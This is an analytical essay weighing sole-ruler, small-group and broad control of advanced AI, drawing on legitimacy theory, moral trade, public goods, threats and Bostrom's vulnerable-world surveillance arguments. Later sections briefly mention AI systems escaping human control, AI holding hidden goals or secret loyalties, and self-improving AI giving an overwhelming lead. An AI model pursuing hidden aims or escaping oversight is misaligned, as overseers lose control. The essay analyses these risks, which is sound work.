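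A vote would not be enough to solve the problem. Suppose 90% of adults voted to give the ruler permanent control. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which has to be informed and can be taken back. The vote might justify her first day in power, but nobody could reverse it afterwards, and people born later would never have voted. She also could not claim that people consent by staying. Lazar thinks that staying can confer authority only if people have a reasonable alternative, and a ruler of the whole world leaves them nowhere else to go.

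AI also makes it possible to govern without giving orders. Lazar imagines "Pre-Emptopolis", a virtual city where people spend most of their lives and where the software prevents them from hitting or robbing anyone and blocks messages that violate the designers' norms. There is no need for police or even for laws. It still makes sense to ask who gave the designers the right to decide what people can do, so the right to govern must cover more than the right to command and punish.

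Ordinary law works mainly because people know the rules and choose to follow them. It therefore has to be public, and people can disobey it openly and invite others to join them. Lazar calls these features "accidental virtues", because a state gets them without aiming for them. Pre-Emptopolis has neither feature, so he counts the ability to resist among the requirements of legitimate power. If people could resist without losing much and don't, their restraint suggests at least some endorsement of their rulers. But the kind ruler couldn't treat peace and quiet as evidence of support in a city where people can't resist.

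The kind ruler would also struggle to meet the liberal ideal of public justification, which is that governments should justify their decisions by reasons that people with different ideas of a good life can share. A legislature can get close to this by forbidding the worst conduct and staying silent about the rest. Lazar argues that the designer of a system through which people live and talk has less room to stay silent, because people can do only what the system enables. Even if the ruler allows all speech, her systems still have to rank the posts people see, so she can't avoid favouring some views over others, and nobody else has a say in which.

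*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) examines philosophers' theories of legitimacy based on consent, public reason and democratic authorisation, and finds that all of them were made for states and fit automated decision systems badly. This makes it hard to say when an AI system is itself legitimate. It matters less in the test case, where a human being directs the systems and we can still ask whether she has the right to do so. The paper also warns against confusing legitimacy with public acceptance, expertise or efficiency, all of which a popular and well-advised ruler could claim.

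### Does a council do better than one person?

Replacing the sole ruler with a council of nine would not in itself end domination on Pettit's account, because a group can dominate people as easily as an individual can. Requiring the councillors to agree unanimously before they act protects each of them from the others, but everyone outside the council still depends on the goodwill of the group. On Lazar's view of liberty, a council might be somewhat better than a sole ruler, because several people must go along with a wrongful decision. That advantage disappears if the members think alike or trade favours.

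Kolodny thinks it would be a category mistake to rank a person beneath a collective body, because only individual people can be superiors and inferiors. On this view, nobody is inferior to the council as such, but each councillor is an individual with far more power than anyone outside. Oddly, billions of people therefore have nine superiors instead of one, though each of the nine has less power than a sole ruler would. But a sole ruler's subjects are at least equals among themselves, whereas a ruling party's top body often has ranks of favoured officials beneath it.

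Lazar measures how concentrated power is by the ratio of the people under it to the people who control it. With eight billion people, that ratio is eight billion to one under a single ruler and about 890 million to one under a council of nine. The public has authorised neither arrangement, so both fail his test of authority. All three arguments therefore count against small-group control almost as strongly as against single-ruler control. Their best reason for preferring the council is that it may be less likely to do something terrible, which depends on how it behaves.

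### Results and competence

In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power and that only democracy's results can justify it. A vote is a small amount of power over other people as well as oneself, and it is hard to see why anyone should have a right to power over others regardless of how they use it. If another system reliably did better at protecting what matters to people, that system would be more just. On this view, nobody has a complaint against the kind ruler unless an available alternative would do better.

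Jason Brennan adds that bad voters can wrong the people they govern. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares an electorate to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence or didn't understand it, it would be unjust to enforce their verdict on the defendant, and he thinks it is also unjust to enforce an incompetent electorate's decisions. He therefore argues for trying out "epistocracy", in which people who know more about politics have more power. Voters who pass a test might get extra votes, for example.

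Lazar replies that competence and good ends may give someone a strong claim to authority, but that the person doesn't have authority until the community licenses them to govern. This restates the disagreement more than it argues against Arneson, who would ask why the licence matters if people are no better off for it. David Estlund gives a fuller answer in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where he calls inferring a right to rule from knowing best the "expert/boss fallacy". Someone may be right about what other people should do without being entitled to make them do it, especially if those people can reasonably deny that person's expertise.

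Obedient AI weakens the argument from competence in another way. Much of a ruler's competence would come from her AI systems, and a public that directed the same systems would have the same expertise available, though whether it would use that expertise well is an empirical question. The ruler herself would mostly contribute judgement about which ends to pursue, and there is no test for that comparable to a test of political knowledge. Brennan's jury analogy also counts against her, because if people have a right to competent government, they have reason to object to a ruler whom nobody could remove if she proved incompetent.

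Arneson's view is harder to answer in the test case, because the case stipulates that everything turns out well. Two societies could have people who are equally rich, safe and free to speak, and differ only in that one governs itself and the other has a kind ruler. Anyone who thinks the self-governing society is even slightly better has to reject a purely instrumental view. The judgement that it is better seems more plausible, but it doesn't establish how much better.

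### Is oligarchy almost as bad as catastrophe?

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks that losing control to a few people could be nearly as bad as losing control to AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he writes that AI oligarchy and tyranny "may not be much better than AI Armageddon". He supports this with a scenario he considers possible rather than likely, in which three processes greatly amplify AI's economic, political and social effects.

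In one scenario, a few AI companies absorb much of the world economy, merge their interests with those of the security services, and can punish a country by cutting off its access to essential systems. Elites who no longer need other people's work have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. Meanwhile, people stop learning skills because they can't compete with AI, which makes them even easier to replace. Eventually the elite might need less energy to get what it wants from machines than from people, and might see no reason for everyone else to exist. The companies could gain this much power only if competitors struggled to catch up with them, but the change in elites' incentives and the loss of skills could happen even without such a lead.

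Carvalho argues that nobody would choose this society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it. That is convincing if most people in it are destitute or dead, which could be nearly as bad as extinction for people alive today. Someone concerned with the very long term would still want to know what the survivors went on to do.

His argument is about misery rather than the lack of a say, though, so it doesn't apply to the kind ruler. Behind the same veil, almost anyone would choose a comfortable life under her over extinction. The argument does cast doubt on whether her kindness would last. She and her successors would get nothing they needed from keeping billions of people well, so they would have to keep choosing to do it. A small group would be in the same position, and Carvalho warns against both oligarchy and tyranny. His remedies combine dispersed access with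 collective control, and include stronger competition policy, national AI systems outside the United States, and choosing some legislators by lot.

### How much political values can weigh

Defenders of these values don't claim that they outweigh everything. Lazar accepts that a good enough end could justify authoritarian means if no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable. Even then, he thinks there would be a "moral residue", meaning that people would still have been wronged. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit treats freedom from domination as a goal to promote rather than a constraint that no one may breach, so he can accept some domination to prevent more. He can also prefer a kind master to a cruel one, because he says freedom from interference still matters when two regimes do equally badly on domination.

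Suppose humanity has a chance *p* of surviving if the public controls AI and a higher chance *q* if a sole ruler does, and that extinction has a value of 0. Suppose also that a surviving future is equally good in both cases, except that having no say under the ruler removes a share *s* of its value. Public control is then better overall if *s* is greater than 1 − *p*/*q*. With invented chances of 80% and 90%, the lack of a say would have to remove more than a ninth of the future's value, or about 11%. If the chance under public control were 89%, a loss of just over 1% would be enough. Political values can therefore easily decide between arrangements that are about equally safe, but they must matter a great deal to outweigh a large difference in the chance of survival.

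The same formula covers differences in how good the future is, if *p* and *q* stand for the future's expected value under each arrangement before subtracting anything for the lack of a say. If that value were twice as high under a sole ruler, the lack of a say would have to remove more than half of it for broad control to be better. People who think nearly all value lies in rare excellent futures may expect differences that large, in either direction.

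Treating the loss as a share of the future's value assumes that the loss grows with the number of people who live under the arrangement. Pettit's and Kolodny's reasons support this assumption, because they apply equally to people born in a thousand years, who would also live under someone else's power. The size of the future therefore isn't enough by itself to make political values irrelevant. If only people alive now had a claim to a say, their loss would be a fixed amount, which would become negligible next to a future containing trillions of people.

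The emergency exception also has limits. Lazar means powers that a government assumes in response to a grave and urgent threat, and he thinks such cases should be rare. A dangerous period in AI development might well qualify and could justify temporary powers, but nobody could make a single ruler give them up once the danger had passed.

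## The case for broad control from moral disagreement and bargaining

Broad control may also lead to better results, which would matter even to someone who thinks nobody has a right to a share of power. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few people will ever aim at what is best, whatever that turns out to be. If many people hold power, those few can get much of what they want by bargaining with everyone else, whereas a small ruling group may include none of them. The argument matters most if near-best futures are so rare that nobody would reach one by accident.

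### Would a sole ruler discover what is best?

Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of leading to a mostly great future. On this view, a ruler with superintelligent advisers would work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it and bring it about. The number of rulers would then hardly matter, because a council or a public with the same advisers would reach the same conclusion.

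They doubt this, partly because people agree less about values than they seem to. Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal, so people with very different goals can all favour them. That agreement may break down once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. For example, a life engineered for maximum pleasure might be uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, and someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying preferences would consider it a poor one. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it could drive their views apart, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

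Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think superintelligent advice would be enough, even though it could correct factual errors and bad logic. If objective moral truths exist, they would probably strike most people as alien, so a ruler might learn them without caring about them, or prefer not to learn them. If no such truths exist, nothing guarantees that two people who reflect carefully will end up with the same values. Even two people who wanted as much happiness as possible would need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. A ruler might also never ask for such advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong.

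A more hopeful argument is that a ruler who owned galaxies would soon run out of personal comforts to buy, so even a weak wish to do good might decide how they spent the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources will go to whatever people never get enough of, but they point out that this might be something selfish, such as more galaxies to collect or more shrines to themselves. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion they could earn on their $16 trillion of wealth. This is weak evidence about a future ruler, and billionaires look more generous when their giving is compared with their spending, since they reinvest most of their income. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill put the philanthropic share of spending at perhaps 20–50%.

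Most members of the public wouldn't aim at the best future either, for the same reasons. The case for spreading power therefore depends on what a minority that does aim at it could get through trade.

### How moral trade works

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animal suffering and much less about global poverty. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally, but he would find giving up meat only slightly inconvenient. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will start giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the change alone, and each thinks the deal makes the world better. Kaufman (2015), in *Ethics trading*, describes a smaller trade he makes with a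 vegan friend who misses cheese. He sometimes passes up meat that he would otherwise have eaten, and in exchange the friend can have some cheese.

Trade is possible even between direct opponents. Ord imagines two colleagues who each plan to donate $1,000, one to a campaign for gun control and the other to a campaign against it. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so both do better by their own standards if they instead give the money to a charity they both like.

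With advanced AI, groups might trade over much more than donations. Suppose most people want the common-sense utopia described earlier and a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get a future close to the best possible by its own standards, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies and the minority doesn't mind where happiness occurs. Groups that differ in how patient they are or how much risk they will accept could also trade. Sometimes groups could share the same resources. People who value only pleasure and people who mainly value wisdom might create a society whose members were both blissful and wise.

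Trade today depends on trust, because Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats. Ord suggests solutions such as deposits that a cheat would lose. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts very hard to break and to find good deals at almost no cost. But Ord points out that each party also has to believe the other wouldn't have made the change anyway, and a contract can't solve that problem. People also have an incentive to behave badly so that somebody will pay them to stop. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat for this reason.

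A moral trade can also be bad for people who take no part in it. Ord thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade. A whole population comes much closer to meeting that condition than a council does. Nine councillors could all gain by trading with one another at everyone else's expense.

Trade helps the best moral view only if somebody holds it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a minority that might be as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. At that rate, a council of nine chosen at random would have about nine chances in a million of including one of them. The minority might also disappear. In a discussion of MacAskill's *How to make the future better*, a reader worried that AI-optimised persuasion would replace human debate and end moral progress even if nobody concentrated power. The reader added that a sufficiently wise ruler could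 deliberately set up new ways to make progress.

### Shared goals and the problem of free riders

The gains from trade shrink if every group wants as many resources as it can get and values each additional galaxy as much as the last. Two such groups can't satisfy each other through small sacrifices, because each loses the full value of every galaxy it gives up. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade may then add little, even between people whose views look similar. They imagine two people who both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship. Each could make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

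Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, calculates how limited these gains are. When two such people each own a galaxy, a perfect compromise at most doubles what each of them gets. To gain a hundredfold, a hundred people would have to find a single use of their galaxies that was nearly ideal by all their different standards, and such a use probably doesn't exist.

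Much larger gains are possible if everyone also cares a little about the same thing. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which only they value, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Suppose each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, each would choose the simulations. But if they all agree to create civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies they value a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

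Ten rulers in the same position would make no such deal, because each would give up one galaxy to gain ten that are each worth a thousandth as much to them. In this model, a small group therefore behaves just like a sole ruler. How many people need to share power depends on how much more they value private goals than shared ones. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor consider ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

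They also work through an example that includes basic needs. Total wealth is $100 trillion, and there are 10 billion people, who each value a dollar spent on their own private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared goal. A sole ruler spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on private projects. If 10 billion people divide the money equally and act separately, they spend $4 trillion on basic needs and $96 trillion on private projects. If they coordinate, they spend $1 trillion on basic needs and $99 trillion on the shared goal. In this example, neither dictatorship nor wide distribution without coordination puts any money towards the shared goal.

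Coordination is hard because each person would most like everyone else to pay. Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods* describes a kingdom in which every noble would prefer that all the nobles gave to the peasants, but no noble finds it worth giving alone. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor hoped that superintelligent AI would let people solve it by voluntary contract, but concluded that free riding is surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even modify their own minds to stop caring about the shared goal, so that they could refuse to pay. This favours collective control, which includes the power to tax, over dispersed access, in which everyone controls their own resources.

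These results depend on what people want. One way to model how people behave today is to assume that everyone spends a fixed fraction of their income on shared goals, whatever the price. In that case, coordination wouldn't make them spend more. For some other preferences, spreading resources more widely would reduce spending on shared goals. The shared goal might also be worthless or bad. For example, people might coordinate to fund the punishment of heretics if everyone cared slightly about it.

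A reader of MacAskill's piece objected that a sole ruler might also have trading partners elsewhere in the universe. Under a proposal called evidential cooperation in large worlds, the ruler assumes that the universe contains huge numbers of agents who reason in similar ways. The ruler can't affect what those agents choose, but can treat his or her own choice as evidence about theirs. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think this could give even a dictator a strong reason to fund widely shared goals. But this would work only if the ruler accepted a disputed theory of rational choice and was willing to give up galaxies because of it.

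### Drawing rulers at random

A simple model helps show when the number of rulers matters. Suppose a share *p* of the population has the right values, and we pick *n* rulers from it at random and give them equal power. (People who don't believe in objective moral truths can read "the right values" as the ones they would endorse after careful reflection.) Real rulers aren't a random sample, but this assumption separates the effect of their number from the effect of who seeks power. The value of the future is 0 if no ruler has the right values and 1 if all of them do.

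The chance that at least one ruler has the right values is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the results for an invented *p* of 5%.

| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one has the right values | Standard deviation of their share of power | Expected value if value is proportional to their share | Expected value if value is the square root of their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 22 points | 0.05 | 0.05 |
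| 10 | 40% | 7 points | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2 points | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Very many | Almost 100% | Almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The first column of percentages makes the case for having many rulers look stronger than it is. A sole ruler has the right values only 5% of the time, but then controls everything. A hundred rulers almost always include somebody with the right values, but on average such people hold only 5% of the power. If value is proportional to their share of power, the expected value is the same in both cases, and adding rulers only makes the result more predictable. This is roughly the situation when every group wants as many resources as possible and no compromise suits them.

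Having more rulers helps if the first few per cent of power are worth more than the next few. Trade can make this true, because a minority with a little power can bargain for the concessions that others mind least. If value rises with the square root of power, for example, a minority with 1% of the power achieves 10% of the possible value, and one with 10% achieves about 32%. In that case, ten rulers do nearly three times as well as one, and a hundred do about as well as any larger number.

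In a discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), the Effective Altruism Forum commenter OscarD observed that a smaller group is more likely to contain nobody with the right values, but also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of such people. Concentration therefore does harm on average only if there are diminishing returns, so that having 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as having 1%. MacAskill replied that he and Moorhouse had meant to make this argument. Moorhouse suggested, less confidently, that more rulers might help even without diminishing returns, because each would have more potential trading partners.

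The curve could also bend the other way. If one serious flaw can ruin a whole society, people with the right values might need nearly all the power to achieve much. If value is the square of their share of power, the expected value is 0.05 with one ruler, about 0.007 with ten and 0.0025 with a very large number, so a sole ruler does best. This could happen if everyone had to live under one set of institutions and a majority's mistakes affected everything. It is less likely if groups can run their own parts of the universe, because mistakes in one galaxy needn't spoil another. The bargaining argument therefore works best when people with different values can live apart.

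### Majorities that ban the best things

Suppose instead that a majority of the rulers decides everything and nobody trades. If 60% of people have the right values, a sole ruler has a 60% chance of having them, while a majority of an eleven-member group has them about 75% of the time. With 101 members, the chance rises to about 98%. If only 40% of people have the right values, the chance falls as the group grows, from 40% with one ruler to 25% with eleven and about 2% with 101.

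This is a problem for the case for broad control, because Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people with the right values to be a minority. At *p* = 5%, the chance that most members of an eleven-person group have the right values is only about six in a million, compared with a 5% chance that a sole ruler does. Broad control without trade could therefore be the least likely arrangement to produce a great future.

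Moorhouse and MacAskill list majority rule among the things that could block trade, because a majority might ban something that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values very highly. Their example is that most rich countries prohibit distributing MDMA and psychedelics, which some people value greatly and which arguably do little harm to society. In the far future, the best experiences might be just as unfamiliar, and a majority that found them distasteful could outlaw them everywhere. Voters might also support a ban to show loyalty to their social group, without thinking much about its effects.

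A minority could try to bargain its way out of a ban. Ord describes how small parties that hold the balance of power already do something similar when they support several government bills in exchange for the policy they care about most. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped supporters of Al Gore and Ralph Nader in different states swap votes. Gore's supporters in safe states could vote for Nader, who needed 5% of the national vote to qualify for federal funding, while Nader's supporters in swing states voted for Gore. An appeals court later ruled that such exchanges were legal if they were honest and involved no money. These deals were possible because people cared about different things and the rules let them trade away what they cared about less.

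When people bargain can matter as much as what rule they use. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people today would be satisfied with goods that require only a tiny share of the universe's resources. A bargain struck now could provide those goods and leave most distant resources for others. Once people are extremely rich, they may be harder to satisfy because what they still want may take unlimited resources.

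Not knowing who will win can also make a deal possible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources before either knows which would otherwise dominate. Forethought's summary of the paper compares this to insurance, since nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. An early deal is also risky, because the parties might commit themselves before they have worked out what they want.

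### Threats as a cost of having many rulers

Bargaining gives people an incentive to make threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that this differs from trade because Bob is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. People with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to those who do.

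Carrying out even a small number of threats could be disastrous. In another footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If bads count only as much as goods, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources would have done and one for the harm they do instead. MacAskill provisionally counts bads 4 to 10 times as much as goods, which would raise the loss to between 5 and 11 points. If bads count 100 times as much, the future as a whole is worse than nothing.

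MacAskill's estimate largely leaves this danger out. He once thought that a surviving civilisation would on average achieve less than 1% of the best feasible value. He now says 5–10%, partly because of the prospects for moral agreement and trade. He considers trade a good reason for optimism, at least when risks of astronomical suffering are set aside. Threats could cause such suffering, so people who give those risks a lot of weight have little reason to take comfort from his figures.

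Cruelty can be added to the random-draw model in the same way. Suppose a share *q* = 1% of people would commit atrocities if they had the power. A sole ruler then has a 1% chance of being cruel. If ten rulers can each act alone, the chance that at least one is cruel is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and with a hundred rulers it is 63%. The same calculation applies to ten rulers who can each carry out threats. The real risk from threats could be higher, because a ruler who doesn't enjoy cruelty may still gain by threatening it.

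These figures measure the chance of some cruelty rather than the amount. If one of ten rulers is cruel, that ruler controls only a tenth of the resources, and cruel rulers hold 1% of all power on average however many rulers there are. If harm is proportional to the resources used to cause it, the expected harm is also the same. But a small share of power may be enough to do a great deal of harm, since destroying something is often easier than building it. Moorhouse made the related point, in his reply to OscarD, that moral views on which extra goods matter less and less are usually more sensitive to bads, so people who favour many rulers because of the good they could do should also count the additional ways of doing harm.

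The risk almost disappears if every ruler can veto cruelty. Ten rulers would then commit an atrocity only if all ten were cruel, and if each has a 1% chance of being cruel, the chance of that is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. That number is only illustrative, because it assumes that each ruler's character is independent of the others'. If a cruel founder filled the other nine seats with people like himself, the group would be no safer than he would be alone. But a group of ten whose members can check one another is still far safer than one whose members can each act alone, and much safer than a sole ruler if at least some members are independent.

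If each member could veto anything, one member could block projects that others cared about until they paid, which is another kind of extortion. Such a veto could also rule out the best things even more effectively than a majority can. If 60% of people would tolerate an unfamiliar good, a randomly drawn group of ten would all tolerate it only 0.6% of the time. The most promising rule therefore seems to be a veto over serious harm, combined with freedom for each group to use its own share of resources as it likes.

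That resembles liberal government with strong individual rights. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that markets and democratic institutions could continue to handle reasonable disagreement in the far future, and that people should adapt these institutions instead of inventing radically new ones. Rights could protect minorities from bans, and taxes could pay for shared goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that existing law punishes blackmail and lets people escape contracts made under duress, but doesn't exclude every threat that would destroy value. They suspect the line is hard to draw objectively. People who disagree about whether animals or digital minds matter will disagree about what counts as cruelty, so they may disagree about when a veto applies.

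In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, OscarD favoured having fewer separate powers, worried that rivalry lasting into the settlement of space could lead to war, threats and a wasteful race for resources. The United States and China could instead agree to build a joint superintelligence that aims at the good as both understand it. This would keep several outlooks represented without giving each its own means of carrying out threats. But if only two governments negotiated the superintelligence's aims, people whose values neither government shared would have nothing to bargain with.

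How rulers make decisions therefore matters as much as how many there are. If each of ten rulers has a 1% chance of being cruel, the risk of an atrocity is nearly 10% if any of them can act alone and close to zero if each has a veto. Moving from one ruler to many makes a great future more likely if minorities can trade, but less likely if an unenlightened majority controls everything. Dispersed access gives minorities resources to trade with, but it exposes everyone to threats unless a common authority can stop them. Collective control can provide that authority and fund shared goals, but it needs limits on what a majority can forbid.

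## The case for concentrated control as the lesser evil

Advanced AI might give almost anyone the means to kill millions. Some people therefore think that control by one person or a small group would be the lesser evil, because it would keep those means from most people. They can hold this view and still accept that a sole ruler wrongs everybody else and that bargaining among many people tends to produce better futures, since neither point matters if somebody destroys civilisation first.

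### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's scenario, the scientist who discovered the easy method couldn't keep it secret for long, because other scientists would work it out too, and warning them would give it away. Governments might confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

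Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve the most dangerous problems between states. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

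Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want to cause destruction might lower the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. It could be one, a thousand or a million. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere across a range of three to six powers of ten, halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of a power of ten, or 5–10% of the range.

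Bostrom argues that a general defence would need both policing and global governance. The police would have to be able to intercept anybody who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, he calculates, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. Global governance would have to be strong enough to prevent wars between great powers and to make every state police its own territory. A country that refused to monitor its citizens to protect their privacy would endanger everyone else, much as a failed state does when it shelters pirates.

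He doesn't conclude that the world should build all this. Surveillance on that scale could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government that fell under a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everyone abhors and to settle disputes that could end in catastrophe. But he accepts that a single dominant superpower that could impose its rules in an emergency would be enough for this limited purpose.

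In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could end arms races and prevent a destructive rush to claim resources in space, but it would also put "all the eggs in one basket". Today, a badly governed state may lose people to other countries, adopt technology from abroad or fall behind its rivals, and its citizens can see that other countries do better. None of this would help under a bad singleton. But a singleton doesn't have to be a dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, which could let many independent groups pursue their own goals.

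### Why dispersed AI might be unstable

In 2026 a version of the argument appeared that is about AI itself, or more exactly about AI that can design both new weapons and better AI. It goes like this:

1. If most people can direct such AI, some of them will use it to build weapons of mass destruction or to seize power.
2. Defence would have to work against every weapon that such AI could invent, which is unlikely.
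3. Safety therefore depends on stopping people before they build the weapons or the better AI.
4. As computers and factories become smaller and more efficient, stopping people will require close surveillance of nearly everything they do.
5. Whoever runs that surveillance will have the concentrated power that dispersal was supposed to prevent.

On this view, past balances of power are weak evidence that a balance between owners of advanced AI would hold, because no earlier weapon could design its own successor. A rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but an AI system that can improve AI might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Its owner therefore has a reason to strike before somebody else does. Even people who would prefer to leave everyone alone might strike first because they can't trust the others, and the most ruthless would have the advantage.

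One possible compromise is to give the public AI strong enough to restrain the leading power but too weak to produce superweapons. Such a level may not exist, because a power that can stop anyone else from building a superweapon can probably also overpower everyone else whenever it likes. Supporters of dispersal might reply that private firearms can't defeat an army either, but still make oppression harder. The analogy is weak if the army consists of machines that never refuse to fire and the ruler can stop news of resistance from spreading.

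The argument applies only to AI that could threaten everyone by taking over, producing superweapons or quickly creating other AI that could do either. It doesn't apply to today's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so its supporters can consistently think that spreading those models makes the world safer. It also doesn't show that concentrated control is safe. A slowdown would be better if rival developers would agree to one. A small group whose members cooperate would probably also be safer than one ruler, because an exceptionally cruel member would have less influence on the result. A group that took its instructions from the public would be better still. Some supporters are optimistic about a sole ruler because they think secure power improves people, but someone can accept all five steps of the argument without believing that.

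The argument also depends heavily on the risk of AI takeover. Each additional developer adds another chance that someone will build a system that escapes human control, and developers racing one another have less time to check that their systems are safe. If all the AI is obedient, this reason for having fewer developers disappears, and the choice between concentration and dispersal becomes much closer.

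Slowing down and dispersing power can also go together. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the nonprofit AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. The delay would leave years to prepare defences and institutions. So the case for concentration is strongest for people who think a slowdown is impossible. But anyone who could enforce an exclusive claim to advanced AI could probably enforce a slowdown too.

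### Racing, war and misuse

80,000 Hours lists three ways in which concentrating power might reduce other risks. A developer without competitors would have no commercial reason to rush its safety work. If one country held all the power, great powers couldn't go to war with each other. And if only one actor had AI that could help build biological weapons, there would be far fewer people who might misuse it.

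All three benefits depend on control already being concentrated. The contest for that control might be fiercer than the race it would end, and 80,000 Hours points out that powerful people would take bigger gambles if they expected the loser to lose everything. Bostrom likewise warns against trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power, though he adds that trying to prevent one can be dangerous too.

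How much risk is worth accepting in a struggle for sole control depends on the alternative. Suppose the alternative has a probability *d* of ending in catastrophe, and sole control, once established, has a lower probability *c*. The struggle then reduces the total risk only if its own probability of catastrophe is below 1 − (1 − *d*)/(1 − *c*). With invented figures of 30% for unrestricted dispersal and 5% for sole control, that limit is about 26%. But if regulation and treaties could bring the risk under broad control down to 10%, the limit would fall to about 5%. Sole control therefore looks much better than it is when people compare it only with unrestricted dispersal.

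80,000 Hours thinks a combination of regulation, international agreements, technical work and better tools for public reasoning might manage the same risks without a dictator. Some measures reduce several risks at once. For example, audits that look for hidden goals in an AI system make it harder for a company executive to give the system secret loyalties, and harder for the system to pursue aims of its own. Wider access could also let more people use AI for defence, if the safeguards against misuse worked. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks from AI overall.

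The benefits also don't all require the same kind of concentration. One international project could end the race between developers while answering to many governments. One country could be powerful enough to rule out a great-power war and still be a democracy. Misuse is the only one of the three risks that clearly depends on how many individuals can give orders, but nobody could stop a sole ruler from misusing the technology.

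### Do defences keep up?

Critics of the argument against dispersal reply that the power needed to threaten the whole world changes as defences improve. AI that helps one person design a virus could help somebody else design a cure, police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and a security agency's AI could block a cyberattack. Larger weapons such as nuclear bombs would be easier to detect because they need larger facilities. Weapons that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms, are the most likely to let one person threaten everybody, but defences against those are improving too.

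This reply shows that defenders would have better technology too, but not that they would win in every field. If even one cheap weapon has no good defence, a tiny group could use it to coerce everyone else. The reply also relies heavily on police and security agencies having better AI than any individual. It is therefore a defence of dispersed access under a strong public authority, and someone would have to keep that authority in check.

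Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a more detailed plan for strengthening defence, which he calls "d/acc". It means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). Examples include air filters, vaccines that local hospitals can make from published instructions, and software that people can prove to be secure. Buterin argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, because when attack is easy, people either fight until somebody wins and rules over the rest or accept a permanent protector.

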